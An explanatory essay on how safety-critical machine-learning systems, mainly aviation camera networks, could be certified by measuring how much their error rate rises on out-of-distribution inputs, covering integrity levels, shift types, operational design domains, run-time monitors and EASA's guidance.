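# Measuring how far AI performance falls outside the training distribution before deployment

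## How safety-critical systems are certified and what out-of-distribution means

A machine-learning system learns its task from examples instead of written rules. Developers might collect a hundred thousand labelled photographs, adjust a neural network until its answers match the labels, and test it on photographs they kept back. The training distribution is the population the examples came from, including how often each kind of input occurs in it. Inputs from that population are in-distribution, and inputs from a population that differs from it, even slightly, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Most systems in use eventually receive OOD inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the examples of a medical model that moves to another hospital and a vision system that gets a new camera and a new climate. Accuracy usually falls when this happens, and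 the size of the fall is called the performance degradation.

Measuring how far an AI system's performance drops outside its training distribution, before anyone relies on the system, is as much a problem for safety engineering as for machine learning. Lohn (2020) argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that testers and certifiers may need to know the size of this drop, and that the system could use the same figure to estimate its own confidence. The two fields count failures differently, though, and use different terms for the conditions in which a system will work.

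### What testers and certifiers do

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes certification as the scrutiny of an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. A tester supplies part of the evidence by running the system under chosen conditions and recording what goes wrong. A certifier judges whether the argument and evidence together are good enough to allow the system into service.

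In aviation, the manufacturer applies for approval, and the authority (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) decides which regulations apply. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. Engineers employed by the companies and approved by the FAA do much of the checking. Authorities certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

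*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, explains that nobody certifies a car's equipment separately. A new vehicle model must meet national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily adopt further industry standards. On European railways, an independent assessor examines the safety case before the operator can apply for approval.

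### Grades of required reliability

Certifiers want more evidence when a failure would be more harmful. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one in a billion) or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, 10⁻⁵ for major ones and 10⁻³ for minor ones.

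Rushby recounts how the one-in-a-billion figure was derived. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in all, and each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than about once in 10⁷ × 100 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 aircraft, but the figure has not changed.

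DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, assigns airborne software one of five design assurance levels based on the worst condition it could cause, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) down to E (no effect on safety). Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could still control the car. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A up to D, or none at all. An airbag that fires unprompted is an ASIL D failure, and the loss of a rear-view camera is ASIL B. Lohn points out that automation pushes systems toward higher ASILs because a driver who is no longer paying attention cannot control the car.

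IEC 61508, which serves industry in general, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. Lohn lined up the scales by approximate tolerable failure rate:

| Failures per hour | Aviation (DO-178C) | Cars (ISO 26262) | General industry (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | A | | |
| 10⁻⁸ | | D | SIL 4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | B and C | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | | A | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻³ | D | | |
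| above 10⁻³ | E | | |

For equipment that operates only occasionally, IEC 61508 has a second scale that limits the probability of failure per use, from 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. All these levels apply to functions, so a single component need not meet a function's level by itself. For example, two independent ASIL B parts can together serve an ASIL D function.

The numbers are rough. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists SIL 3 at 10 failures per billion hours, ten times stricter than Lohn's entry. Its figures for cars agree with Lohn's but cover only random hardware faults.

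That restriction matters because nobody can count software failures the way they count worn-out relays. Lohn quotes two standards on this. According to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, estimating how likely a single software function is to fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on past records. According to DO-178C, the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Delseny and colleagues distinguish random errors, which can strike hardware at any time and follow a probability distribution, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recur whenever the same circumstances do. ISO 26262 covers both kinds for hardware but only systematic errors for software.

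Certifiers therefore ask software developers for evidence of correctness. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, had 66 objectives for reviews, tests and documents. Level A software had to meet all of them, and level D software had to meet 28. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the objectives are all about correctness, while the requirements for failure conditions are tolerable rates, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

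A trained network fits this scheme badly. Like other software, it normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Yet it gets some share of pictures wrong with no faulty line of code to repair. One can estimate that share by counting wrong answers on a sample of pictures, but the estimate is only as good as the sample. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the current software standards do not apply to machine learning, and that new ones must deal with both kinds of error.

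### What a held-out test set measures

The standard sample is a held-out test set. Developers shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Because the split is random, the held-out pictures come from the same cameras, seasons and places as the training pictures, in the same proportions. Testing on them shows whether the network has merely memorised its examples or learned something that applies to new examples of the same sort, but not whether the population they came from resembles the one the system will meet in use.

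In symbols, let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution in use, and R_P(f) the average error of a model f over inputs from P. The held-out test estimates R_P(f). A certifier cares about

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)],

and the bracket is the performance degradation. A larger held-out set gives a sharper estimate of R_P(f) and leaves the bracket as unknown as before. Even a perfect score on every input that P can produce need not constrain what the model does on inputs that P never produces, as *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses.

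### Kinds of shift

Suppose a network uses pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose to report whether a runway is in view. Let x be the picture and y the right answer. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between training and test in the joint distribution P(x, y). That distribution equals both P(x)·P(y | x) and P(y)·P(x | y), and several of the named types of shift differ in which factor changes.

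Under covariate shift, the mix of pictures, P(x), changes, but the right answer for each picture stays the same. For example, the developers trained on summer photographs, and the airline now flies in winter haze or fits a different lens.

Label shift changes P(y), the share of each answer, while runways and empty fields look as they did before. Suppose half the training pictures contained a runway, but over a whole flight only one frame in a thousand does. A network that finds every real runway and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty frames will then be wrong in about ten of every eleven reports. (Some writers use the term differently. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) it refers to inputs whose right answer is a class absent from the training set.)

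In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, an operator might decide that a runway with a closure cross painted on it no longer counts as a runway. The correct label changes even though the images stay the same, so inspecting the images alone would not reveal the shift.

Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups in the data but not the groups themselves. Suppose the network errs on 2% of bare runways and 20% of snow-covered ones, and 1% of the training pictures showed snow. The held-out error is then about 2.2%. On a northern route where 40% of the runways are snow-covered, the error is 9.2%, even though every kind of picture on that route was also in the training data.

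Real deployments mix these types of shift. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. For example, haze counts as covariate shift as long as the runway remains visible. Once the haze hides the runway, the picture no longer contains the answer, and the assumption that the right answer stays the same for each picture fails. Some assumption of this sort is still unavoidable, since no model can generalise to a distribution that has nothing in common with its training data.

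### The operational design domain

Safety engineers call the stated set of conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from the car industry. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to aircraft. The method starts with all the foreseeable conditions in which the whole aircraft must work, then allocates a portion to each subsystem and finally to the learned model. Each portion is described by parameters and their ranges, including weather, brightness, altitude, speed and sensor health. In the paper's example, a learned component for take-off has a domain from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The model inside that component has a smaller domain, starting at sea level, because there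 is too little data on take-offs from below sea level.

An operational design domain (ODD) is a specification that people write, while the training distribution depends on whatever data they managed to collect. An input can therefore lie inside one and outside the other. If a runway camera's ODD includes snow but its training data has no images of snow-covered runways, a snowy approach is inside the ODD but out-of-distribution. If the training data includes night landings but the manufacturer later restricts the system to daylight, a night image is in-distribution but outside the ODD.

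A written domain can also be wrong. In the take-off example, the engineers specified altitude and Mach number but left out air temperature. In warmer air than the training flights had, the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number, so the model receives an ordinary pair of values and returns a response suited to other conditions. The input lies inside the ODD as written, though a better description would have excluded it. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to catch such cases in operation, because the feature that would expose them is not among the listed parameters. For image classifiers, it is difficult even to define clear boundaries of this kind, according to *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023).

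### The dispute over "out-of-distribution"

Researchers disagree about what "out of distribution" (OOD) should cover. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives a strict definition, in which the training set determines what is OOD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some people reserve the term for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, defines OOD data as input outside the application domain, which is close to meaning input outside the operational design domain (ODD).

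The best-known problem with the strict reading is that it seems to exclude too much. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, imagines a network that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway, and a picture with an eagle in the top left corner. No training picture had an eagle in it, so this one could never have come from the training distribution, yet everyone would expect the network to cope. Valentin argues that describing the intended distribution in words (all feasible runway pictures, in clear sky, between 300 and 3,000 feet) would not solve the problem, because one could always add another property. Even a precise description, he argues, would guarantee little about performance, because any finite training set covers it incompletely.

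Valentin calls the term a misnomer for many applications and redefines it by reliability. The definition uses a hypothetical set of networks trained with different random seeds, architectures or samples of the data. An input is in-distribution if it has a right answer, the networks' stated uncertainties are very likely to be well calibrated (to match how often the networks are right), and their predictions are close together. The eagle picture would presumably meet these conditions, but a picture of a cat fails because it has no approach angle to predict. As Valentin concedes, agreement alone is weak evidence because models with a similar structure can extrapolate in the same way and all be wrong.

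Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which looks at the design of run-time monitors, components that reject unsafe predictions while a system operates. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and brightened the test pictures in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with nothing to mark the point at which the pictures became out-of-distribution. Rejecting the whole first brightened set would discard about four right answers for every wrong one, while accepting all the original pictures would let through the 6.3% that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues prefer monitors that detect inputs outside the model's scope, meaning the set of inputs it gets right.

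Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that many detection methods treat a model's high uncertainty as if it meant that the input came from outside the training distribution. A network can be unsure about a blurred image of an ordinary runway, yet confident about an image very unlike its training data.

Valentin and Guérin and colleagues seem to have the better case for a monitor that accepts or rejects one picture at a time, where the only question is whether to trust the model's answer. Their definitions are much less useful for measuring degradation. If OOD means roughly "where the model cannot be relied on", then poor performance on OOD inputs is true by definition, which leaves nothing to measure. The statistical definition treats distribution shift and performance as separate questions, so a model may do well or badly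 on a population that differs from the training distribution. When the model does well, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the data as "in-task" but not in-distribution.

The eagle example is also less puzzling when "out-of-distribution" describes populations and is a matter of degree. A month of approaches at an airport with many eagles is a slightly different population from the training archive, and a tester can measure the network's error on it.

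## Why a certifier needs the size of the fall and not only a warning

Lohn argues that for many systems, a certifier has to estimate how well the model performs on unfamiliar inputs. Even the most celebrated AI models fail far more often than is acceptable in critical systems, even without out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A warning that an input is unfamiliar helps if the system has something safe to do instead of trusting the model, but many systems have no such option.

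### The gap in familiar conditions

The main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In 2020 the best classifiers put the right category first for 85% to 90% of the pictures and among their top five guesses for more than 95%. An error rate of a few percent meets only the weakest per-use level of IEC 61508, SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten uses.

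A system that works continuously is much further from its target. The weakest aviation level with a failure rate attached tolerates about one failure in 1,000 hours. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, the tolerable error rate per picture is

10⁻³ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸,

which means an accuracy of about 0.99999997, the figure that Lohn gives. The lowest automotive level is 1,000 times stricter still. Put the other way round, a classifier that is wrong on 2% of pictures could meet the aviation level only by looking at one picture every 20 hours.

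Models have improved since 2020, but not nearly enough to close this gap. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures by hand and tested 13 models on them. The best model classified 90.0% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy rose to 96.4% on the easiest group, pictures with one labelled object whose old and new labels agreed. At ten pictures a second, even that 3.6% error rate would mean about 1,300 mistakes an hour.

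General-purpose models do somewhat better on elementary questions, such as how many of the mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) put 544 such questions to 18 models, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. This probably understates its everyday reliability, because the test includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. But even if its everyday error rate were a hundred times lower than on the test, it would be about 8,000 times too high for the ten-pictures-a-second system.

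Engineers who build critical systems describe the same gap. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), from the train maker Alstom, reports that the accuracy target for AI models is typically 80–99%, and that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a similar comparison from the chair of a US National Academies study.

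Wrong labels make it hard even to measure the gap. Kisel and colleagues found that 4.3% of the pictures they checked showed nothing from any ImageNet category. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked at 15 tests that people regarded as solved and whose remaining errors they blamed on bad questions. Bad questions and labels did explain more than half of the apparent failures on most of the tests. But real failures remained after the clean-up, and on most of the tests no model got everything right. A test set with 5% bad labels cannot establish an error rate of 1%, let alone 10⁻⁸.

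### When a wrong picture is not a failed system

The calculation above is too strict because it counts every misclassified frame as a system failure, and some errors are harmless. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is dangerous but reading green as red is only a nuisance. A single error may also not matter if the other nine frames in that second are classified correctly. Suppose a system fails only when ten frames in a row are wrong. With an error rate of 3.6% per frame and independent errors, the chance of that is 0.036¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Over the 36,000 frames in an hour, this gives roughly 10⁻¹⁰ failures, which would satisfy the strictest level in aviation.

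Lohn accepts that designers can make up for a weak component by adding redundancy, giving a human the chance to intervene, or restricting where the system operates. The automotive ratings show how much human control matters. A hazard that could kill someone in a common situation is ASIL D if the driver can hardly control it, but only ASIL B if the driver can easily control it.

How much redundancy helps depends on whether the errors are independent, and often they are not. If snow covers a runway in one frame, it will still cover it ten frames later. In the results from Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get all four of four tries wrong on about two questions in ten million. It actually did so on about 2.1% of the questions, so asking again gained almost nothing.

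Using several different models helps less than expected because they can fail on the same questions. In one set of four near-identical spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three questions caused little trouble. Choosing questions that had defeated earlier models may exaggerate this overlap, but it still matters when designing a system in which three models vote.

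Out-of-distribution conditions are an obvious cause of shared failures, since the same haze reaches every camera on the aircraft. So I don't think the redundancy reply removes the need to measure degradation. A certifier has to know how each component performs in haze to judge whether two components fail independently.

Another objection is that people make mistakes too, and that classifiers already beat them on ImageNet. Lohn concedes that one-in-a-million error rates may be an unfair goal, but replies that engineers have had a century to design critical systems around human fallibility. Authorities could in principle license an AI as they license a pilot, with examinations and supervised hours, though Lohn does not expect this soon. Human operators also differ from one another in ways that copies of one model do not, which gives some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same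 way.

### What a warning can do

OOD detection is valuable where a safe fallback exists and there is time to use it. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) holds that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them, whereas self-driving cars and nursing robots that give out medicine would need one. A system can also rely less on a doubtful component, for example by giving more weight to radar when the camera images look strange.

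Lohn's counterexample is a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger. The car has to swerve or stay on course, whatever distribution its input came from. Military systems that have lost communications are in a similar position, as are cyber defences that must act faster than a person can.

Even a perfect OOD warning would miss many errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that flags every OOD picture and no others, and tested it on 27 collections of OOD pictures with two networks each. Pictures from entirely new categories are the easiest case for such a detector, because the network's answer is bound to be wrong. Even in that case, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on in-distribution pictures.

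Real detectors also raise false alarms. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to locate runways in synthetic landing images and tested it on 79 runways it had not seen. It was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They then added three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, another compared properties such as brightness with the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected correct predictions on 31% of all images. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images they let through, which is not much better than with no monitors.

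The same experiment has a good example of why the size of the fall matters. In the thickest artificial fog, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 29%. The monitor that compared images with the training data rejected about 95% of the foggy images, including most of those that the network got right. A crew with fuel to reach another airport could act on that warning. A crew that had to land would be better served by knowing that the error rate had gone up by nine percentage points. (In Lohn's own tests on altered photographs, accuracy also tended to fall gradually.)

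### An integrity level for OOD use

Lohn suggests that AI may need a third kind of integrity level, alongside those based on failures per hour and per use, for performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Certifiers would sort inputs into grades, perhaps in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat OOD, far OOD and very far OOD. They would estimate how often each grade occurs in use and set an acceptable failure rate for it. Testers would then measure the model's performance on real samples from each grade, possibly adding artificial ones.

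Lohn describes this in words, but the arithmetic is simple. If grade i makes up a fraction fᵢ of the inputs and the model's error rate on it is eᵢ, the overall error rate in use is

R = Σ fᵢ eᵢ.

Zhao and colleagues use the same sum, but with many small cells of the input space instead of a few grades. They call the set of frequencies the operational profile, a term from software engineering.

Here is an invented example with four grades:

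| Grade | Frequency | Error rate | Frequency × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Near | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Far | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| Very far | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.00030 |
| All inputs | 100% | | 0.00057 |

A held-out test would show an error rate of 0.0001. The error rate in use is 5.7 times as high, and more than half of the errors come from one input in a thousand.

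R is very sensitive to the share of that last grade. If the share doubles to 0.2%, at the expense of the in-distribution share, R rises by about 53% to 0.00087, with no change to the model. Halving the in-distribution error rate, which developers usually work on, would lower the original R by only 8%.

A certifier can also work backwards from a target. Suppose the limit for R is 0.0003 and each grade may use a quarter of it. The error rate on very far inputs must then fall from 30% to 7.5%, while the other three error rates need to fall by only a sixth. Alternatively, the designers could add a detector. If it caught 90% of the very far inputs, equally often whether the model was right or wrong about them, and the fallback were perfectly safe, R would drop to 0.0003. A certifier needs to know the 30% to calculate that benefit. The sum gives every error the same weight, so in practice a certifier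 would want a separate sum for each hazard.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that safety integrity levels (SILs) can hardly be carried over to machine learning, because the standards use them to select safety measures against software faults. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) acknowledges long-standing reservations about SILs but still considers equivalent standards promising for the most advanced AI models. The 2022 objection seems right about the prescribed measures, but it applies less to Lohn's proposal, which needs only a tolerable failure rate and a way to test for it.

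### How many trials each rate needs

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For the weakest aviation level, this means 3,000 hours without a failure. For the strictest, it means three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of flying with one aircraft.

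The next table applies the rule to the invented example. The third column assumes that testers wait for inputs of each grade to turn up in ordinary use. The last column gives the number of inputs they would have to collect to show that the model is as reliable in that grade as it is in-distribution.

| Grade | Failure-free trials for the example's error rate | Inputs to collect for those trials | Inputs to collect to support 0.0001 |
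|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 30,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Near | 3,000 | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| Far | 300 | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| Very far | 9 | 9,000 | 30 million |

Nine trials for the very far grade show only that the model is right more than 70% of the time. A stronger claim needs more trials, and each takes about 1,000 collected inputs, because only 1 in 1,000 is very far. Testers can produce rare inputs artificially, but then they have to show, for example, that artificial snow affects the model as real snow does. The rare grades are also likely to be the most varied. Nine very far inputs might include volcanic ash, a cracked lens and a flooded runway, with hardly any repeats.

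The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten frames from the same second are closer to one trial than to ten. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of a runway together when they divided their data, because such images are so alike. Their test set has 2,212 images but only 79 runways. If errors depend mostly on the runway, even a perfect score would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 4%. Having few test questions limits the claim in the same way. The largest of the cleaned tests from Vendrow and colleagues has 274 questions, so a perfect score on it would support a limit of about 1.1%.

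A model that just meets the requirement, with a true error rate of exactly p, has only a 5% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. To pass about three times in four, it would need a true error rate of about a tenth of p.

### Ways to grade distance

Before anyone can count the inputs in each grade, they need a rule for assigning them. Lohn mentions several mathematical measures. The Mahalanobis distance applies to a single input x:

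d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is a list of features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several features, d can also be large because the combination of values is unusual. If the air in the training flights was always colder at higher altitudes, warm air at high altitude has a large distance, even when the temperature and altitude are each ordinary.

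For images, engineers usually compute the Mahalanobis distance from features inside the network, and the result depends heavily on which features they choose. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance separated the dogs from the training categories with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A certifier who relied on this distance would have graded many of the dogs as in-distribution, although the network could not have classified any of them correctly.

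The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two whole populations. For a training distribution P and a distribution in use Q, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)].

In the earlier example of a northern route, 40% of runways have snow, against 1% in the training data. If we count only whether a runway has snow, the divergence is about 1.2. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.46, so the order matters. If Q includes anything that P never produces, the divergence is infinite, however harmless the new thing is. The divergence would also be about 1.2 if the same proportions described white and yellow runway markings, a difference that might not affect the error rate. The Hausdorff distance, which Lohn also lists, is the largest gap between any member of one set and the nearest member of the other, so a single unusual picture can determine it.

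Lohn suspects certifiers may have to settle for qualitative grades, like those car makers already use for severity, exposure and controllability. An expert can decide without a formula that light haze is near the training data and volcanic ash is very far from it, and weather records can then show how often each occurs. But two experts may draw the lines differently, and the conditions that seem strange to people may not be the ones the network handles badly.

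### The frequencies are unknown too

The sum requires frequencies from actual use, which nobody has before deployment. Training data is a poor guide to them because developers often collect similar numbers of examples of every category, however common each is in the world, so that the model learns them all. Zhao and colleagues estimate the operational profile from their existing data by assuming it is a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, but they warn that this assumption may not hold. Scale is another difficulty. Their demonstration already uses 62,500 cells for inputs that are just points in a square, and a photograph has far more than two dimensions.

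Errors in the frequencies matter most where the model is weakest. Zhao and colleagues' variance formula multiplies the uncertainty about each frequency by the square of the corresponding error rate. In the invented example, the very far grade therefore gets nine million times the weight of the in-distribution grade.

Counting at least needs no labels, since an airline can record how often its cameras see snow without marking the right answer on each picture. But rare conditions give small counts, which leave their frequency uncertain. Suppose the airline logs 10,000 independent inputs and ten of them are very far. The true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which puts R between 0.0004 and 0.0008. By the same 3/n rule, conditions that never appeared in the log could still make up as much as 0.03% of inputs. If the model got all of them wrong, they would add 0.0003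 to R, as much as the whole very far grade.

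## What regulators and standards ask for

Lohn's grades would give a certifier a rough degradation curve, which plots error rate against how far the inputs depart from the training distribution. Regulators and standards bodies have mostly asked developers instead to define the conditions in which a system should work and test it in those conditions, including difficult weather and noisy sensors. They often also ask developers to detect when the system has left those conditions. Aviation has the most detailed guidance.

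### EASA's objectives for machine learning

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that make some decisions but let a person override them at any time (Level 2). It is mainly a list of numbered objectives, with suggestions for how a manufacturer could meet them.

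EASA calls the objectives a preview of future rules, but it can make them compulsory in a particular project. Its 2022 special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, required applicants to show that they complied with every applicable objective in the first issue of the paper.

The manufacturer starts by defining the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. EASA's definition includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. If a manufacturer designed a runway camera for routes where 1% of runways have snow, a route where 40% do would fall outside the ODD, even though snow is one of the listed conditions.

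EASA also uses the term "novelty" for an input that lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the engineers had included a parameter they left out, such as air temperature in the take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues. An "outlier" is an input outside the range of a listed parameter.

EASA expects a monitor to detect inputs outside the domain and some other function to take over. The details depend on whether the input is outside only the learned component's ODD or also outside the larger system's operational domain, which is usually wider. For example, a landing system might use radio guidance to work in fog that its camera network cannot handle. Outside the larger domain, the system cannot do its job, and EASA asks only that it stay safe, with alerts and procedures for the crew. EASA acknowledges that checking these boundaries may be fairly simple for a few sensor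 readings but is much harder for images.

The manufacturer must also design the system to indicate the level of confidence in its outputs, monitor whether that confidence and the outputs stay within specified limits, and record the results.

### How much testing outside the domain

EASA's robustness objective comes closer to measuring degradation. The manufacturer must test the trained model in adverse conditions, using difficult cases inside the operational design domain, such as snow and fog; out-of-distribution cases; and adversarial cases, which testers design to provoke unexpected behaviour. The manufacturer then repeats these tests on the version of the model that will run on the aircraft.

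The objective does not specify how far from the training data the OOD cases should be, how many there should be, or what error rate is acceptable. Manufacturers choose their own robustness metrics and acceptable levels. One company could test its camera in light haze and another in volcanic ash, and both could report that they had run OOD tests, but their results would not be comparable. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the broader criticism that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

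Another EASA objective is for manufacturers to evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters, which would produce something like a degradation curve inside the domain. Suppose engineers divide each of ten parameters, including brightness and visibility, into five ranges. There are 45 pairs of parameters and 25 combinations of ranges for each pair, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations. If the manufacturer reported an error rate for each combination, a certifier could see how performance changes as, for example, the light fades and the haze thickens.

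That is far more manageable than covering all 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations of ten parameters. But it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a low sun, a wet runway and haze. It also stops at the edge of the domain, where a certifier would most like to know whether the error rate climbs slowly or jumps.

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which sounds like a request for the size of the fall. Such a bound has the form

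P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ.

E_in is the error on the training examples, E_out is the expected error in operation, ε is the largest gap between the two that the manufacturer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap exceeds ε. The manufacturer adds a margin for this gap to the safety assessment.

However, the bound assumes that the training examples are a random sample of what the system will meet in operation. Like a held-out test, it therefore does not cover a move to a snowier route. EASA says that even for familiar inputs, the bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

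EASA limits the consequences of these gaps by restricting what manufacturers can use machine learning for. At first, it will not accept learned components that contain items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. The highest level it will accept is C, which corresponds to major failure conditions. EASA plans to revisit the limit once it has more experience.

### The rules EASA is writing now

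EASA began to turn its guidance into rules in November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. That proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet issued its responses in September.

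In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) described AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The paper suggests that authorities ask whether this evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect and manage performance degradation and data drift (a gradual change in the inputs) after deployment. The second question doesn't call for an advance estimate of how large the degradation will be.

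Such an estimate would be especially useful for the systems EASA has most recently addressed. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Like Lohn's car with a sleeping passenger, a Level 3 system may have nobody to take over in an unfamiliar situation.

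### What a monitor can guarantee

EASA's suggestions for detecting unfamiliar images draw on joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report on the second project, which studied a camera system that spots other aircraft, in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. They stress that for a performance guarantee to hold, both the data used to develop and test the network and the images it actually receives must be representative of its operating conditions.

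Engineers can check for a match only with statistical tests, which provide evidence for or against it but no definite answer. Images are harder to test because a colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and many statistical methods do not work well with so many. Engineers therefore reduce each picture to a few properties. Cima and colleagues suggest brightness, contrast (how much the pixel values vary) and entropy (roughly, how much texture the picture has).

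These checks can show that the pictures in service differ from the development pictures, for example in how their brightness is distributed, but they can't rule out other differences. An airport could repaint its runway markings without changing the average brightness of the pictures.

Correcting the pictures can also hide a problem. Software can brighten a very dark picture until it passes the brightness check, but the picture may still contain less information than one taken in good light.

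Cima and colleagues describe a more surprising error, in which a network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The developers had trained it on pictures of the R66 helicopter, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. A monitor that measured brightness and contrast would probably have accepted the picture of the cone.

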